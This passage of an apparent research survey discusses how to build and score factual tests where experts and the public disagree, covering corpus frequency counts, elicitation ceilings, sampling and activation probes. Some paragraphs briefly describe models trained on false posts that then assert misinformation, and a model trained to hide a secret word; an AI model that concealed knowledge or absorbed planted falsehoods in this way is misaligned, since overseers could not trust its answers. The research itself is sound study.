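Every expert answer should include the date it was given. Economists on the Chicago panel changed their minds about AI and unemployment between 2019 and 2022, and an answer key without dates would hide this. Humanity's Last Exam plans a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, that incorporates corrections and new questions.

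Updating the answer key also changes what the test measures. If a model's training text ends before experts changed their minds, the new key requires the model to give a more accurate answer than the experts in that text. Researchers should therefore keep the old key and report scores against both.

Dating an expert answer doesn't make it more likely to be true, and test builders can update it only after experts notice their mistake. Updating the answer is also circular if test builders treat the latest consensus as proof that the previous one was wrong, since the latest one may be wrong too.

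### Experiments, programs and proofs

Some answers can be checked without relying on expert opinion. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon, and they landed together. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick and offers a switch to the remaining door. Most people think switching makes no difference, but it wins two times in three, as anyone can confirm with a short proof or a computer simulation. Questions like these are excellent divergent items because the answer key would still be correct even if most experts rejected it.

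Programs can also generate answer keys in bulk. *VeRA* (2026) uses programs to write new versions of mathematics problems, and experts who inspected 220 of its questions found no errors. Eleven of these only restated existing problems. If the other 209 were independent, the true error rate would be below 1.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. But questions of the same type share one answer program, so a bug would affect all of them. Counting each of the 149 types once raises this upper limit to 2.0 percent.

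A program or formal proof settles only the question written in code or symbols. A person still has to judge whether that matches the question in ordinary language, and an expert who misreads the Monty Hall rules could prove the wrong answer. Experiments also require judgement, since specialists decide which trials are sound enough to believe. Herrera-Perez and colleagues relied on such judgements when they excluded the 19 reversals that systematic reviews contradicted. If specialists dismiss every trial that conflicts with their opinion, experiments can't correct the answer key.

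Trials allow a test that surveys can't. Researchers could take a model whose training text ends before a trial, use a label-free method to judge whether the treatment works, and score the answer against the trial instead of the earlier guidelines. A method that labelled the claim about compression stockings false would have gone beyond the experts of the time. The test set would need both treatments that passed their trials and treatments that failed, because otherwise a method that labelled every treatment ineffective would get a perfect score. The review by Prasad and colleagues comes close to this balance, with 138 practices that trials confirmed and 146 that they reversed. However, the older text may not contain enough evidence to predict a trial's result, in which case even a perfect elicitation method would fail.

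## Measuring how often each view appears in training text

A label-free method can match a correct expert key simply by choosing the view that is more common in the model's training text. Suppose the expert view is more common for 70 out of 100 divergent items. A method that follows frequency will score 70 percent, but it will fail on every item where a myth appears more often than its correction. This could easily happen, because a base model tends to give higher probability to claims that appear often and in many wordings in its training text.

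Surveys don't show which view is more common in writing. Most adults may believe that blood without oxygen is blue, but few of them write about it, and the people who do include doctors, teachers and journalists debunking the myth. If a method gives the expert answer where the lay view is more common in the text, frequency can't explain its success. A method that gives the lay answer on such a question may only have picked up the more common view, and the model may still represent the expert answer.

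### Counting phrases

Some developers publish the text they trained their models on, so anyone can count phrases in it. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that does this, with an index of 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 6 billion documents. The index sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. The program finds the first and last occurrences and calculates the count from their positions in the index.

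A capital letter or a leading space changes how the program splits a phrase into tokens, so someone counting "blood is blue" has to add up the counts for several variants. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count how often medical diagnoses appear near a patient's symptoms, notes that a query can combine at most four alternatives and can find two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. The paper found that a simple baseline built on counts can match a language model, so answering an expert-level question correctly may take little more than knowing which words usually appear together.

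OLMoTrace traces a model's answer back to matching passages in the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) developed it at the Allen Institute for AI, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps. The program splits the answer into tokens and, starting from each word, finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the training corpus. It then trims partial words and discards any match inside a longer one. In an answer about Celine Dion, one match is "Born on March 30, 1968, in". For a question about veins, OLMoTrace could show whether the model was reciting a sentence and where it came from, but it would miss paraphrases.

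### Judging what a passage claims

Phrase counts can't distinguish people who believe a myth from people who refute it. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which discusses how to write false statements for truthfulness tests, includes a sentence saying that ostriches don't bury their heads, "though people often assume otherwise". That sentence is true but contains most of the myth's words.

To measure how often each view appears in training text, researchers can retrieve passages about the question and classify the position each one takes. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) did this for 32 US Supreme Court cases in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*

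1. They chose keywords for each case and retrieved the documents that contained them. For a case about lethal injection, this found 206 documents in Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models.
2. A language model, Llama 3 70B, rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), or marked it as unrelated.
3. They averaged the ratings for each case and converted the average into a probability of support.

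The researchers rated 80 documents by hand, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the model's was 0.68. Leaving out a fifth of the documents at a time did not significantly change the results.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents instead of searching by keyword, so they didn't depend on well-chosen keywords. But only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. A random sample of that size might contain hardly anything about why veins look blue, so factual questions need a keyword search.

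Classifier errors matter most when they are more common for one view than for the other. On a set of news articles, Ceron and colleagues' classifier recognised 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. If a classifier recognised 59 percent of expert passages and 75 percent of popular ones, it would understate the ratio of expert to popular passages by about a fifth. Test builders should check accuracy separately for each view.

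### The log ratio, with a worked example

Let E be the number of passages that support the expert view and L the number that support the lay view. A simple index is the logarithm of their ratio:

$$R = \log_2 \frac{E + 0.5}{L + 0.5}$$

Adding 0.5 to each count avoids dividing by zero. R is 0 when the views are equally common, 1 when the expert view is about twice as common, and −3 when the lay view is about eight times as common. Ceron and colleagues instead use (S − O)/(S + O), where S and O count documents for and against a policy. Their index falls between −1 and 1, but it barely distinguishes between large imbalances. For 99 passages to 1, their index is 0.98 and R is about 6. For 9,999 to 1, their index is 0.9998 and R is about 13.

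These counts for the question about veins are invented. A search for "blood", "veins" and "blue" returns 1,000 passages, of which 700 are irrelevant, such as descriptions of marble. Another 120 assert that blood without oxygen is blue, 150 refute this claim, and 30 give the physiologists' explanation without mentioning the myth. The phrase "blood is blue" occurs in 240 passages, half of them refutations, and "blood is always red" occurs in 30.

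| What the researcher counts | Expert | Lay | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrases | 30 | 240 | −3.0 |
| Passages, by the claim they support | 180 | 120 | +0.6 |
| The same, without copies of one article | 90 | 120 | −0.4 |
| The same, plus passages found with technical terms | 240 | 120 | +1.0 |
| The same, with formal sources counting 1.5 times | 340 | 130 | +1.4 |

The index changes sign three times, so a researcher who reported only one row could support either conclusion about which view is more common.

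Moving the refutations to the expert side accounts for most of the first change. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) gives some support for this move. Its experiment used Facebook posts claiming that police had made more than 180 arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, when they had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. After further training on the false posts, a model asserted in 15 of 36 answers about the fires that there had been arson arrests. The count was 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the same posts, and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Corrections that repeat a myth at length might have a different effect.

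**Copies.** In the example, 91 of the refutations are copies of one article on different websites, and the third row keeps only one. Whether that is right depends on how the developers handled duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model's developers removed whole duplicate documents and then repeated passages, and that the second step cut another 14 percent of the text. Some copies usually remain. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) mentions near-duplicates and paraphrased templates, and *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that checks that compare whole documents miss passages quoted in otherwise different documents.

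If the copies did reach the model, they should count for more than one passage but far fewer than 91. The Olmo 3 report cites earlier work showing that the benefit of repeating a document drops quickly after a few repetitions.

**Technical vocabulary.** A physiology textbook might explain the colour of veins in terms of haemoglobin and the scattering of light in the dermis, and never use the phrase "blood is always red". The fourth row adds 150 such passages. Phrase counts may also understate the influence of an expert view that appears in many kinds of explanation. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same total amount of text, either as paraphrases of a document or as a mixture of paraphrases and versions rewritten as blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages. The rewritten versions contained the tested phrases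 less often, yet all but the smallest models learned more from the mixture.

Researchers have to know where passages came from before they can weight them by type of source. Ceron and colleagues used web addresses to identify news outlets whose political leaning was already known, and found an imbalance in the same direction as in their classifier's results. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state-media articles, partly to find out how much of this kind of material is in web crawls. For divergent items, the useful lists would cover journals, textbooks, health agencies and forums.

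The weight of 1.5 in the last row is a guess based loosely on *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024). They trained Llama 2 7B on contradictory biographies of imaginary people, each version in a different style. The model preferred the facts in the newspaper version to those in the social-media version 60.7 percent of the time, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Newspapers and scientific reports were about equal. The ratio doesn't show how many forum posts one newspaper article outweighs.

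Test builders also can't safely assume that models give more weight to reliable sources, so they should report the unweighted figure first. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested what happens when a prompt attributes a claim to a source. The change in a model's answers barely correlated with the source's popularity (0.07) or reliability (0.03).

### When the training text is secret

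The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so researchers have to search a substitute. Of the eight models that Xu and colleagues studied, only the two OLMo models had definitely been trained on the corpus the researchers searched. For Llama 3, they searched RedPajama, a public collection. Ceron and colleagues found that the positions expressed in four pretraining corpora were very similar on eight broad policy issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. That is reassuring, but results for a question with only a few hundred relevant passages could vary much more from one corpus to another.

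A researcher could also test the model itself with three openings: "Veins look blue because", "Most people believe that veins look blue because" and "Specialists believe that veins look blue because". For each opening, the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the lay and expert explanations. If the plain opening gives much the same result as the one about most people, the model's default is probably the popular view.

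This is an imperfect way to estimate frequency. Writers often use "most people believe" to introduce a myth they are about to refute, so the phrase may elicit the myth even if few texts endorse it. Mentioning specialists can also affect the answer by itself. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45 to 88 percent of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models.

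Comparing only one wording of each answer can also mislead. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the true answer and divides the other half among ten false ones. The true answer is more probable than any single false one, even though the model is no more likely to be right than wrong. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems. One model gave the correct answer 77.6 percent of the probability when the comparison included only the false answer that had appeared in training, but 59 percent when it included every false answer that the error generator could produce. Researchers should therefore add up the probabilities of many wordings of each view. They should also keep the wordings about equally long, since shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities.

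The plain opening is also circular as an explanation, because it measures what the model tends to say and not why. If a label-free method gives the same answer as the plain opening, frequency may have caused both, but so might something else. Two other probes are closer to measuring the training text:

- *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), includes audits of commercial models. One of its authors, Solomon Messing, later tested newer models by giving them the first half of phrases from state-coordinated media. They completed the second half much more often than the earlier models did. This shows that a model has memorised a text, but not how many copies it saw, and newer models may just be better at memorising.
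- Merullo (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that how often two terms appear together in the training text is closely related to how a model represents the fact that connects them. A formula fitted to one model's representations could estimate term frequencies for another model with different training data. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so it works only when the developers have released the model itself.

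### How frequency affects answers

Models are better at recalling facts that appear more often in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this relationship within and across languages, starting early in training. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports that models also recognise a fact more readily when the sentence has a frequently mentioned subject and a rarely mentioned object than when the two are reversed.

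But models can still be wrong about common topics. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that errors based on strong associations mostly concern popular subjects, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. Many divergent items probably also combine a widely discussed subject with a familiar false answer. For these items, the relevant measure is how often one answer appears relative to the other, and several recent experiments have varied that ratio.

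Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. When the errors were random, the largest model in his main experiment gave the correct solutions 59 percent of the probability, compared with 50 percent if it had only copied the frequencies. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49 percent, so the model had no preference for the truth. If the false rule made up 60 percent of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent it did so in 90 percent. (One false rule of a different kind did slightly worse than the truth at equal frequency.)

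These results fit the distinction between ignorance and misconception gaps. The truth had a small advantage over scattered errors but none over a shared error, which the models favored when it was more frequent. Krestnikov's models were small, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and had no other knowledge that could count against the false rule.

Models that already know a fact are more resistant to false training text about it. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of existing models on texts about 52 well-established facts, such as the atomic number of gold. When 10 percent of the texts gave a false answer, the models gave that answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. They gave it 27 to 33 percent of the time when half the texts were false, and more than 55 percent of the time when at least 90 percent were. Tian and Rizoiu's models preferred the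 false capitals they had learned in at least 95.8 percent of direct tests. But when a guessing game depended on the models' answers to yes-or-no questions, the share of false capitals chosen rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The effect of frequency on a label-free method may therefore depend on the form of the statements it labels.

How often a view appears in training text can't fully explain whether a model gives that view. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave saved versions of the Olmo 3 models some obviously true and false statements as examples, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions, such as whether a day on Mercury is longer than a year there (it is). During training, the models switched back and forth between answering with what sounds true and what is true. The training text was randomly shuffled, so the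 overall balance of views stayed much the same throughout. The researchers suspect that the particular texts in each stretch of training determine which of several competing ways of answering a model uses, an effect that a count over the whole corpus would miss.

### Has anyone measured a full question set?

No published study appears to have measured how often the lay and expert views each appear in training text for a complete set of factual questions on which the two groups disagree. Xu and colleagues came closest. For a set of Supreme Court cases, they had survey answers from at least 1,500 Americans per case, the justices' votes, a measurement of the training text and the models' answers. The two OLMo models' answers correlated with the positions in their training corpus at 0.57 and 0.63, while most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with public opinion. This supports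 measuring the text instead of relying on surveys. But the cases depend on values as well as law, so the justices' votes can't serve as an expert answer key.

Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between training text and model answers, but over only eight policy issues. They stress that this correlation doesn't prove causation. Gürdal and Torul suggest that models do worse on newer economics statements because less text discusses them, but no one has tested this by counting that text.

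Distinguishing 60 percent accuracy from guessing takes 194 divergent items. At 1,000 passages per item, measuring them would mean classifying about 194,000 passages, which a small classifier could do with little compute. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) used a classifier with 355 million parameters to sort documents into for, against and neutral. Its average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.89 on topics it hadn't seen in training.

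Researchers could then fit a curve that relates R to the probability p that a label-free method gives an item the expert label:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a + bR$$

Here b shows how closely the method follows frequency, and a shows whether it favours the expert view when both views are equally common. Suppose two methods both have b = 0.69. The first has a = 0, so it gives the expert label to 80 percent of items where R is 2, 50 percent where R is 0 and 20 percent where R is −2. The second has a = 1.39, so its figures are 94, 80 and 50 percent. On a set where the expert view is usually about four times as common, both methods would score well, but only the second would do better than chance on items where the two views are equally common.

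## Telling missing knowledge from failed elicitation

A model may not retain the expert view even when that view is common in its training text. A wrong answer on a question where experts and the public disagree can therefore come from *missing knowledge*, where the model doesn't know the expert answer, or from an *elicitation failure*, where it knows the answer but the method doesn't bring it out.

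Let k be the share of items for which the model holds the expert answer, r the share of those answers that a method brings out, and g the chance of matching the key on the other items. Suppose that whenever the method misses an answer the model holds, it gives the popular wrong one. Then:

$$\text{accuracy} = k\,r + (1 - k)\,g$$

Suppose each question has four options, and a model that doesn't know the answer guesses correctly 25 percent of the time. If the model knows 60 percent of the answers, and the method elicits half of those and gets the other half wrong, accuracy is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 40 percent. If the model knows only 20 percent and the method elicits all of them, accuracy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25, also 40 percent. Researchers should improve the method in the first case and use a different model or different questions in the second.

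A score of 40 percent fits any k from 20 to 100 percent, given a suitable r. That range depends on g. A model that never learned the physiologists' explanation has probably still read the myth. If it always repeats the myth when it doesn't know the explanation, g is 0 and k must be at least 40 percent. Researchers therefore need evidence about k that doesn't come from the method's score.

### Golden labels and the gap recovered

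The usual approach is to give the same model golden labels, in a prompt or through fine-tuning, and use the resulting accuracy as the supervised ceiling. Researchers can then report the *gap recovered*:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{unaided model}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{unaided model}}$$

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a version of this measure in 2023 for strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, with the weak model's accuracy as the starting point. In an example on science questions from Lang, Huang and Li's *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the weak model scored 64.7 percent, the strong model trained on its labels by their method scored 83.3, and the ceiling was 93.4, so the method recovered 65 percent of the gap. The measure can also be negative. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, one training method left the strong model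 less accurate than the weak model, so the gap recovered was minus 11 percent.

If golden labels only bring out answers the model already holds, k and g cancel out of the formula for the gap recovered. Suppose k is 0.6, g is 0.25, and the unaided model, the label-free method and the golden labels bring out 50, 80 and 90 percent of the answers the model holds. Their accuracies are then 40, 58 and 64 percent, so the gap recovered is 18/24, or 75 percent. It would be 75 percent for any other k above zero, so researchers can compare methods without knowing how many of the answers the model holds.

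The measure becomes unstable when the gap between the unaided model and golden labels is small. On the task of guessing which blog post a man wrote, Wen and colleagues reported accuracies of about 65 percent for the unaided model and 80 percent for golden labels, while Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75 and 78 percent. One point of accuracy is 7 percent of the first gap and 33 percent of the second. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the prompt format explains part of the discrepancy. Wen's prompts ended in a space, and Llama models tend to continue such text with a number because they usually attach the space to the front of the next word.

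Golden examples in a prompt can inflate k by revealing a pattern in the answers. On a set containing only two-option divergent items, the examples would show that the popular answer is always wrong. A model that held no expert answers but recognised the popular ones could then score 100 percent by rejecting them. Including control questions on which the public is right prevents this. The examples can also show the model what the researchers want, as they would in Wen's task of preferring poems that mention the sun, where knowledge of poetry doesn't help.

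Golden prompts can also understate k, because a few examples may not bring out all of the model's knowledge, and the result depends on the format. Fine-tuning on golden labels usually brings out more, but it may also add knowledge.

### How Shrivastava and colleagues tested the ceiling

Shrivastava and colleagues investigated which parts of internal coherence maximization account for its good results. The method searches for labels the model can predict from one another. They used Wen's four tasks: judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), choosing the better of two replies to a user (Alpaca), judging answers to questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and the blog task. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the maths and Llama 3.1 70B for the rest.

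The simplest baseline put examples with random labels in the prompt, half marked true and half false. The best simple method tested, the consistent bootstrap, used bootstrapped prompting, which feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. It also applied a consistency check to each round of labels. For each question, the program marked the answer with the highest truth score as true, along with any answers that agreed with it, and marked the rest false. If no answer scored above zero, it marked them all false. In the prompting version, the final labels served as examples for the test questions. In the fine-tuning version, the model labelled 512 statements, trained on them, and then labelled the next 512 with its updated weights.

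| Gap recovered | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Consistent bootstrap | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels contain no answers, so they can't have raised k. Their success suggests that much of the gap on these tasks came from the model not recognising the task or the answer format. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of golden labels. On the maths problems, random labels reached at most about 61 percent, compared with about 68 percent for golden labels.

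These experiments used about 2,000 training examples. Alpaca and GSM8K have more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000. The golden-label ceiling rose by about ten points. Most label-free methods didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50 to 55 percent accuracy after one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse but gave no improvement over the small training sets. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test internal coherence maximization at this size.

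They say the ceiling is higher because large fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new. In the invented example above, suppose golden fine-tuning raised k from 0.6 to 0.8 while still bringing out 90 percent of the answers the model knows. The ceiling would be 77 percent instead of 64, and the gap recovered would fall from 75 to 49 percent, even though the label-free method brought out as much as before. A ceiling from a small golden set is therefore a fairer target for elicitation, though even 2,000 labels may teach the model something. To limit this, researchers could fine-tune on golden labels for economics and test on physiology, since the economics labels can teach the task but hardly any of the physiology answers.

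TruthfulQA is the closest of the four tasks to a set of divergent items, but its results are the least reliable. Shrivastava and colleagues kept Wen's consistency rule to allow a comparison, and that rule leaks the answer key by forcing all the false answers to a question to share a label. If a model has an independent 40 percent chance of recognising each of four false answers, it has an 87 percent chance of recognising at least one (1 − 0.6⁴), and the rule can then give it the labels of the other three. False answers that contradict one another also look odd when they are all labelled "True", which may push a search towards marking them all false. The leak raises the score without changing what the model knows, so the gap recovered on TruthfulQA is probably too high.

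### Asking many times

Repeated sampling needs no labels in the prompt. Researchers ask a question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and check whether the expert answer ever appears. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on training models to be honest about what they know, uses six samples. If each sample had at least a 50 percent chance of being correct, all six would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. But a model might have learned the expert answer but give it only one time in 20. Six samples would then miss it 74 percent of the time, while a hundred would miss it less than 1 percent of the time.

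Sampling overstates k when a question has few possible answers, because a model that is guessing will eventually give the right one. On a two-option question, this takes only a few tries. Open-ended questions are a better test, as is requiring the expert answer in more than half of the samples.

It can also understate k by a lot. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) compared what models could recall with what they had stored, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as *encoded* if the model could supply it when given the original article text up to the point where the fact appears. It counted as *known* only if the model correctly answered four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to say which band played its first gig there. The model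 passed a question if more than half of eight sampled answers were correct.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, and at most 20 percent of those they hadn't encoded. Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5 percent from the most-read, but directly recalled 63 and 85 percent of these, respectively.

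Specialist explanations are often rarer than the myths they contradict, so a large model may well have stored an explanation that it seldom gives. Smaller models, which researchers often use for label-free experiments, are more likely to lack it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85 percent in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23 percent in the largest, with 27 billion.

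Giving a model the opening of an article can overstate k if the model can guess the answer from the opening. Calderon's team filtered out guessable facts, but a textbook paragraph about how skin scatters light practically explains the colour of veins before stating it.

Asking a model to reason first raises the estimate of what it knows. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) took up to 100 samples per question from models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. With reasoning on, more questions got at least one correct answer, in some cases nearly twice as many, even though most questions asked for a single fact. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. Reasoning that mentioned invented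 facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer. This is a risk on questions where experts and the public disagree, because a myth could supply the invented fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models don't reason their best on recall questions by default, so even the estimate with reasoning may be low.

### Reading the answer from activations

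Researchers can also train a probe on a model's activations, using correct answers as labels, and look for answers that the model never writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring rule ranks the correct one higher. The paper compares scoring rules that use only the model's output probabilities with a probe that reads its activations, and calls the difference in measured knowledge *hidden knowledge*.

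"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions that are hard to guess, such as who someone's spouse is or which company makes a product. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it had not appeared. One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. The answers for Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones, counting the one added, and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's probability of generating each answer was higher for the correct answer in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and a probe trained on its hidden states ranked all eight correctly.

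On average, the probe measured 40 percent more knowledge than the best output-based rule, ranging from 14 percent more for Llama to 57 percent more for Gemma. For 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. For some of these, amounting to 9 percent of all questions, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Some of those rankings may be luck, especially where the model had produced few different wrong answers. If most are real, the model contained the answer to about one in six of the questions that sampling would class as unknown.

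Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly can rely on how hard the question is instead of what the model knows. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained one set of probes on a model's own activations and another on the activations of a different model reading the same questions. Both predicted the first model's mistakes about equally well, largely because models agree on which questions are hard. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the first model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent for facts and none for mathematics. In the small models studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three points over features of the prompt. *Inside-Out* avoids this problem by ranking candidate answers to the same question,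 since the question's difficulty is the same for all of them.

A probe's advantage may also come from a fault in how a model turns what it has computed into an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 percent of the time, and the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89 percent of the time. The output therefore already contained most of the information, but the scores were all on the "yes" side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, and so did putting four solved examples in the prompt. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the scores almost vanished.

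The threshold effect may explain part of the success of Shrivastava's random labels. Examples labeled half "true" and half "false" could correct a model's tendency to say "true" without conveying any answers. This bias also matters for divergent items, but it is easy to remove by comparing the model's scores for the expert and lay statements directly instead of using a fixed threshold.

A simple probe may also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 task-model combinations. In five of them, vectors taken from the model's activations steered its output even though three decoding techniques had all failed to find the answer.

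Researchers can check how reliable these techniques are by testing them on a model that was trained to know a particular answer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, then tried to extract the word. Both questioning the model and inspecting its activations worked. Researchers could similarly train a model on an invented specialist finding and a more common invented myth, then count how often each technique detects the finding.

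### Asking for the specialist's view

The most direct test of whether a model knows the expert answer to a divergent item is to ask what experts say, for example what physiologists say about the colour of veins. If the model can report their answer, the item counts toward k, even if the model doesn't treat that answer as true. Asking about experts may hint that they disagree with the public, which lets the model reject the familiar answer without knowing the right one and so overstates k. Researchers can detect this by asking the same kind of question about matters on which experts and the public agree, and by leaving out the answer options.

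Telling the model that it *is* a specialist works less well. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found that prompts such as "You are a world-class physics expert" don't reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, while telling a model that it is a layperson or a young child often lowers it. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert roles lowered accuracy in all four subject areas of MMLU. Describing the person asking can lower accuracy more. According to *Who's Asking?* (2025), models lost up to 55 percent of their accuracy on medical research questions when that person had no connection to the subject. A low score after such a prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the answer.

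Follow-up questions test whether a model knows more than a memorised sentence. After it explains that skin and tissue make veins look blue, a researcher could ask what colour a nurse sees when drawing blood from one. A model that answers "blue" has memorised the explanation without understanding it. However, a follow-up can give away the missing fact, as a question about the scattering of light would. A model can also know a correct answer without knowing the explanation, as many people do. A model's expressions of doubt don't reveal much about what it knows either. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), invented historical events were 2.39 times as surprising as real ones to a model trained only on classical Chinese texts, measured by the probabilities it gave the words. Yet the model used more words of uncertainty on questions it knew, because such phrases are a convention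 of classical prose.

### Sorting the items before scoring

No single test can show whether a model holds an answer, but several together can sort the items well enough. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a starting point in *KScope*. They ask each question in 20 wordings, collect 100 answers, and use a series of statistical tests to assign one of five statuses: the model consistently gives the right answer, consistently gives a wrong one, wavers between a few answers that include the right one, wavers between a few that don't, or has no preference.

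Using many wordings matters because a model can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) took questions that a seven-billion-parameter model had answered correctly and changed their wording, format, context or language. The model was then right 84 percent of the time on the half of the questions for which its internal representations were more stable, and 66 percent of the time on the other half.

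A divergent item needs more than the KScope tests, because a consistently wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the expert answer. A model may repeat the blue-blood myth in all 100 samples and still correctly complete a passage from a physiology textbook. The following procedure adds tests for that case. Researchers should run it on the same base model that the label-free methods will use, before scoring any of those methods.

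1. Write 20 open versions of each question, and collect 100 answers with a few golden examples in the prompt. The examples should come from other topics and include questions on which the public is right.
2. Find three specialist passages that lead up to the answer without giving it away. Cut each off just before the answer, and collect eight continuations of each.
3. Ask what specialists in the field say, again 100 times, along with control questions on which specialists and the public agree.
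4. Grade every answer as expert, lay or other, and apply the rules below.

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| Known | The expert answer makes up more than half of the answers in at least two of the three tests |
| Unknown | The expert answer never appears in any test |
| Undecided | Everything else |

The cut-off of one half follows Calderon and colleagues, and a different cut-off would move some items between classes. For some "unknown" items, the model will encode the answer but never state it, as in *Inside-Out*. A probe that ranks the candidate answers to each question could find some of these items, and researchers could move them to "undecided".

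Suppose that 110 of 200 two-option items test as known, 50 as unknown and 40 as undecided. Then k is probably between 55 and 75 percent. If a label-free method gives the expert answer on 77 of the 110 known items, r is about 0.7 on those items, with no need to assume a guess rate. The unknown items serve as a check, because a method that matches the key on 40 of those 50 must be using something other than the model's knowledge, such as a consistency rule that leaks the key or a difference in style between expert and lay statements.

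Sorting means the test needs more items. Telling 60 percent accuracy from guessing takes 194 known items, so if 55 percent are known, the full set needs about 350. Sorting also favours methods that rely on prompting, because items count as known only if a prompt can bring out the answer. Scores on the undecided items therefore belong next to the main result, since a better method has the most room to improve on them.

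## What label-free methods have achieved on such questions

No published experiment appears to have run a label-free method on questions chosen because surveys found that experts and the public disagree on them. The nearest substitute is TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, but it has no survey figures. Other experiments either contrast the truth with something other than popular belief or use questions so specialised that the public has no opinion on them.

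### Internal coherence maximization on misconceptions

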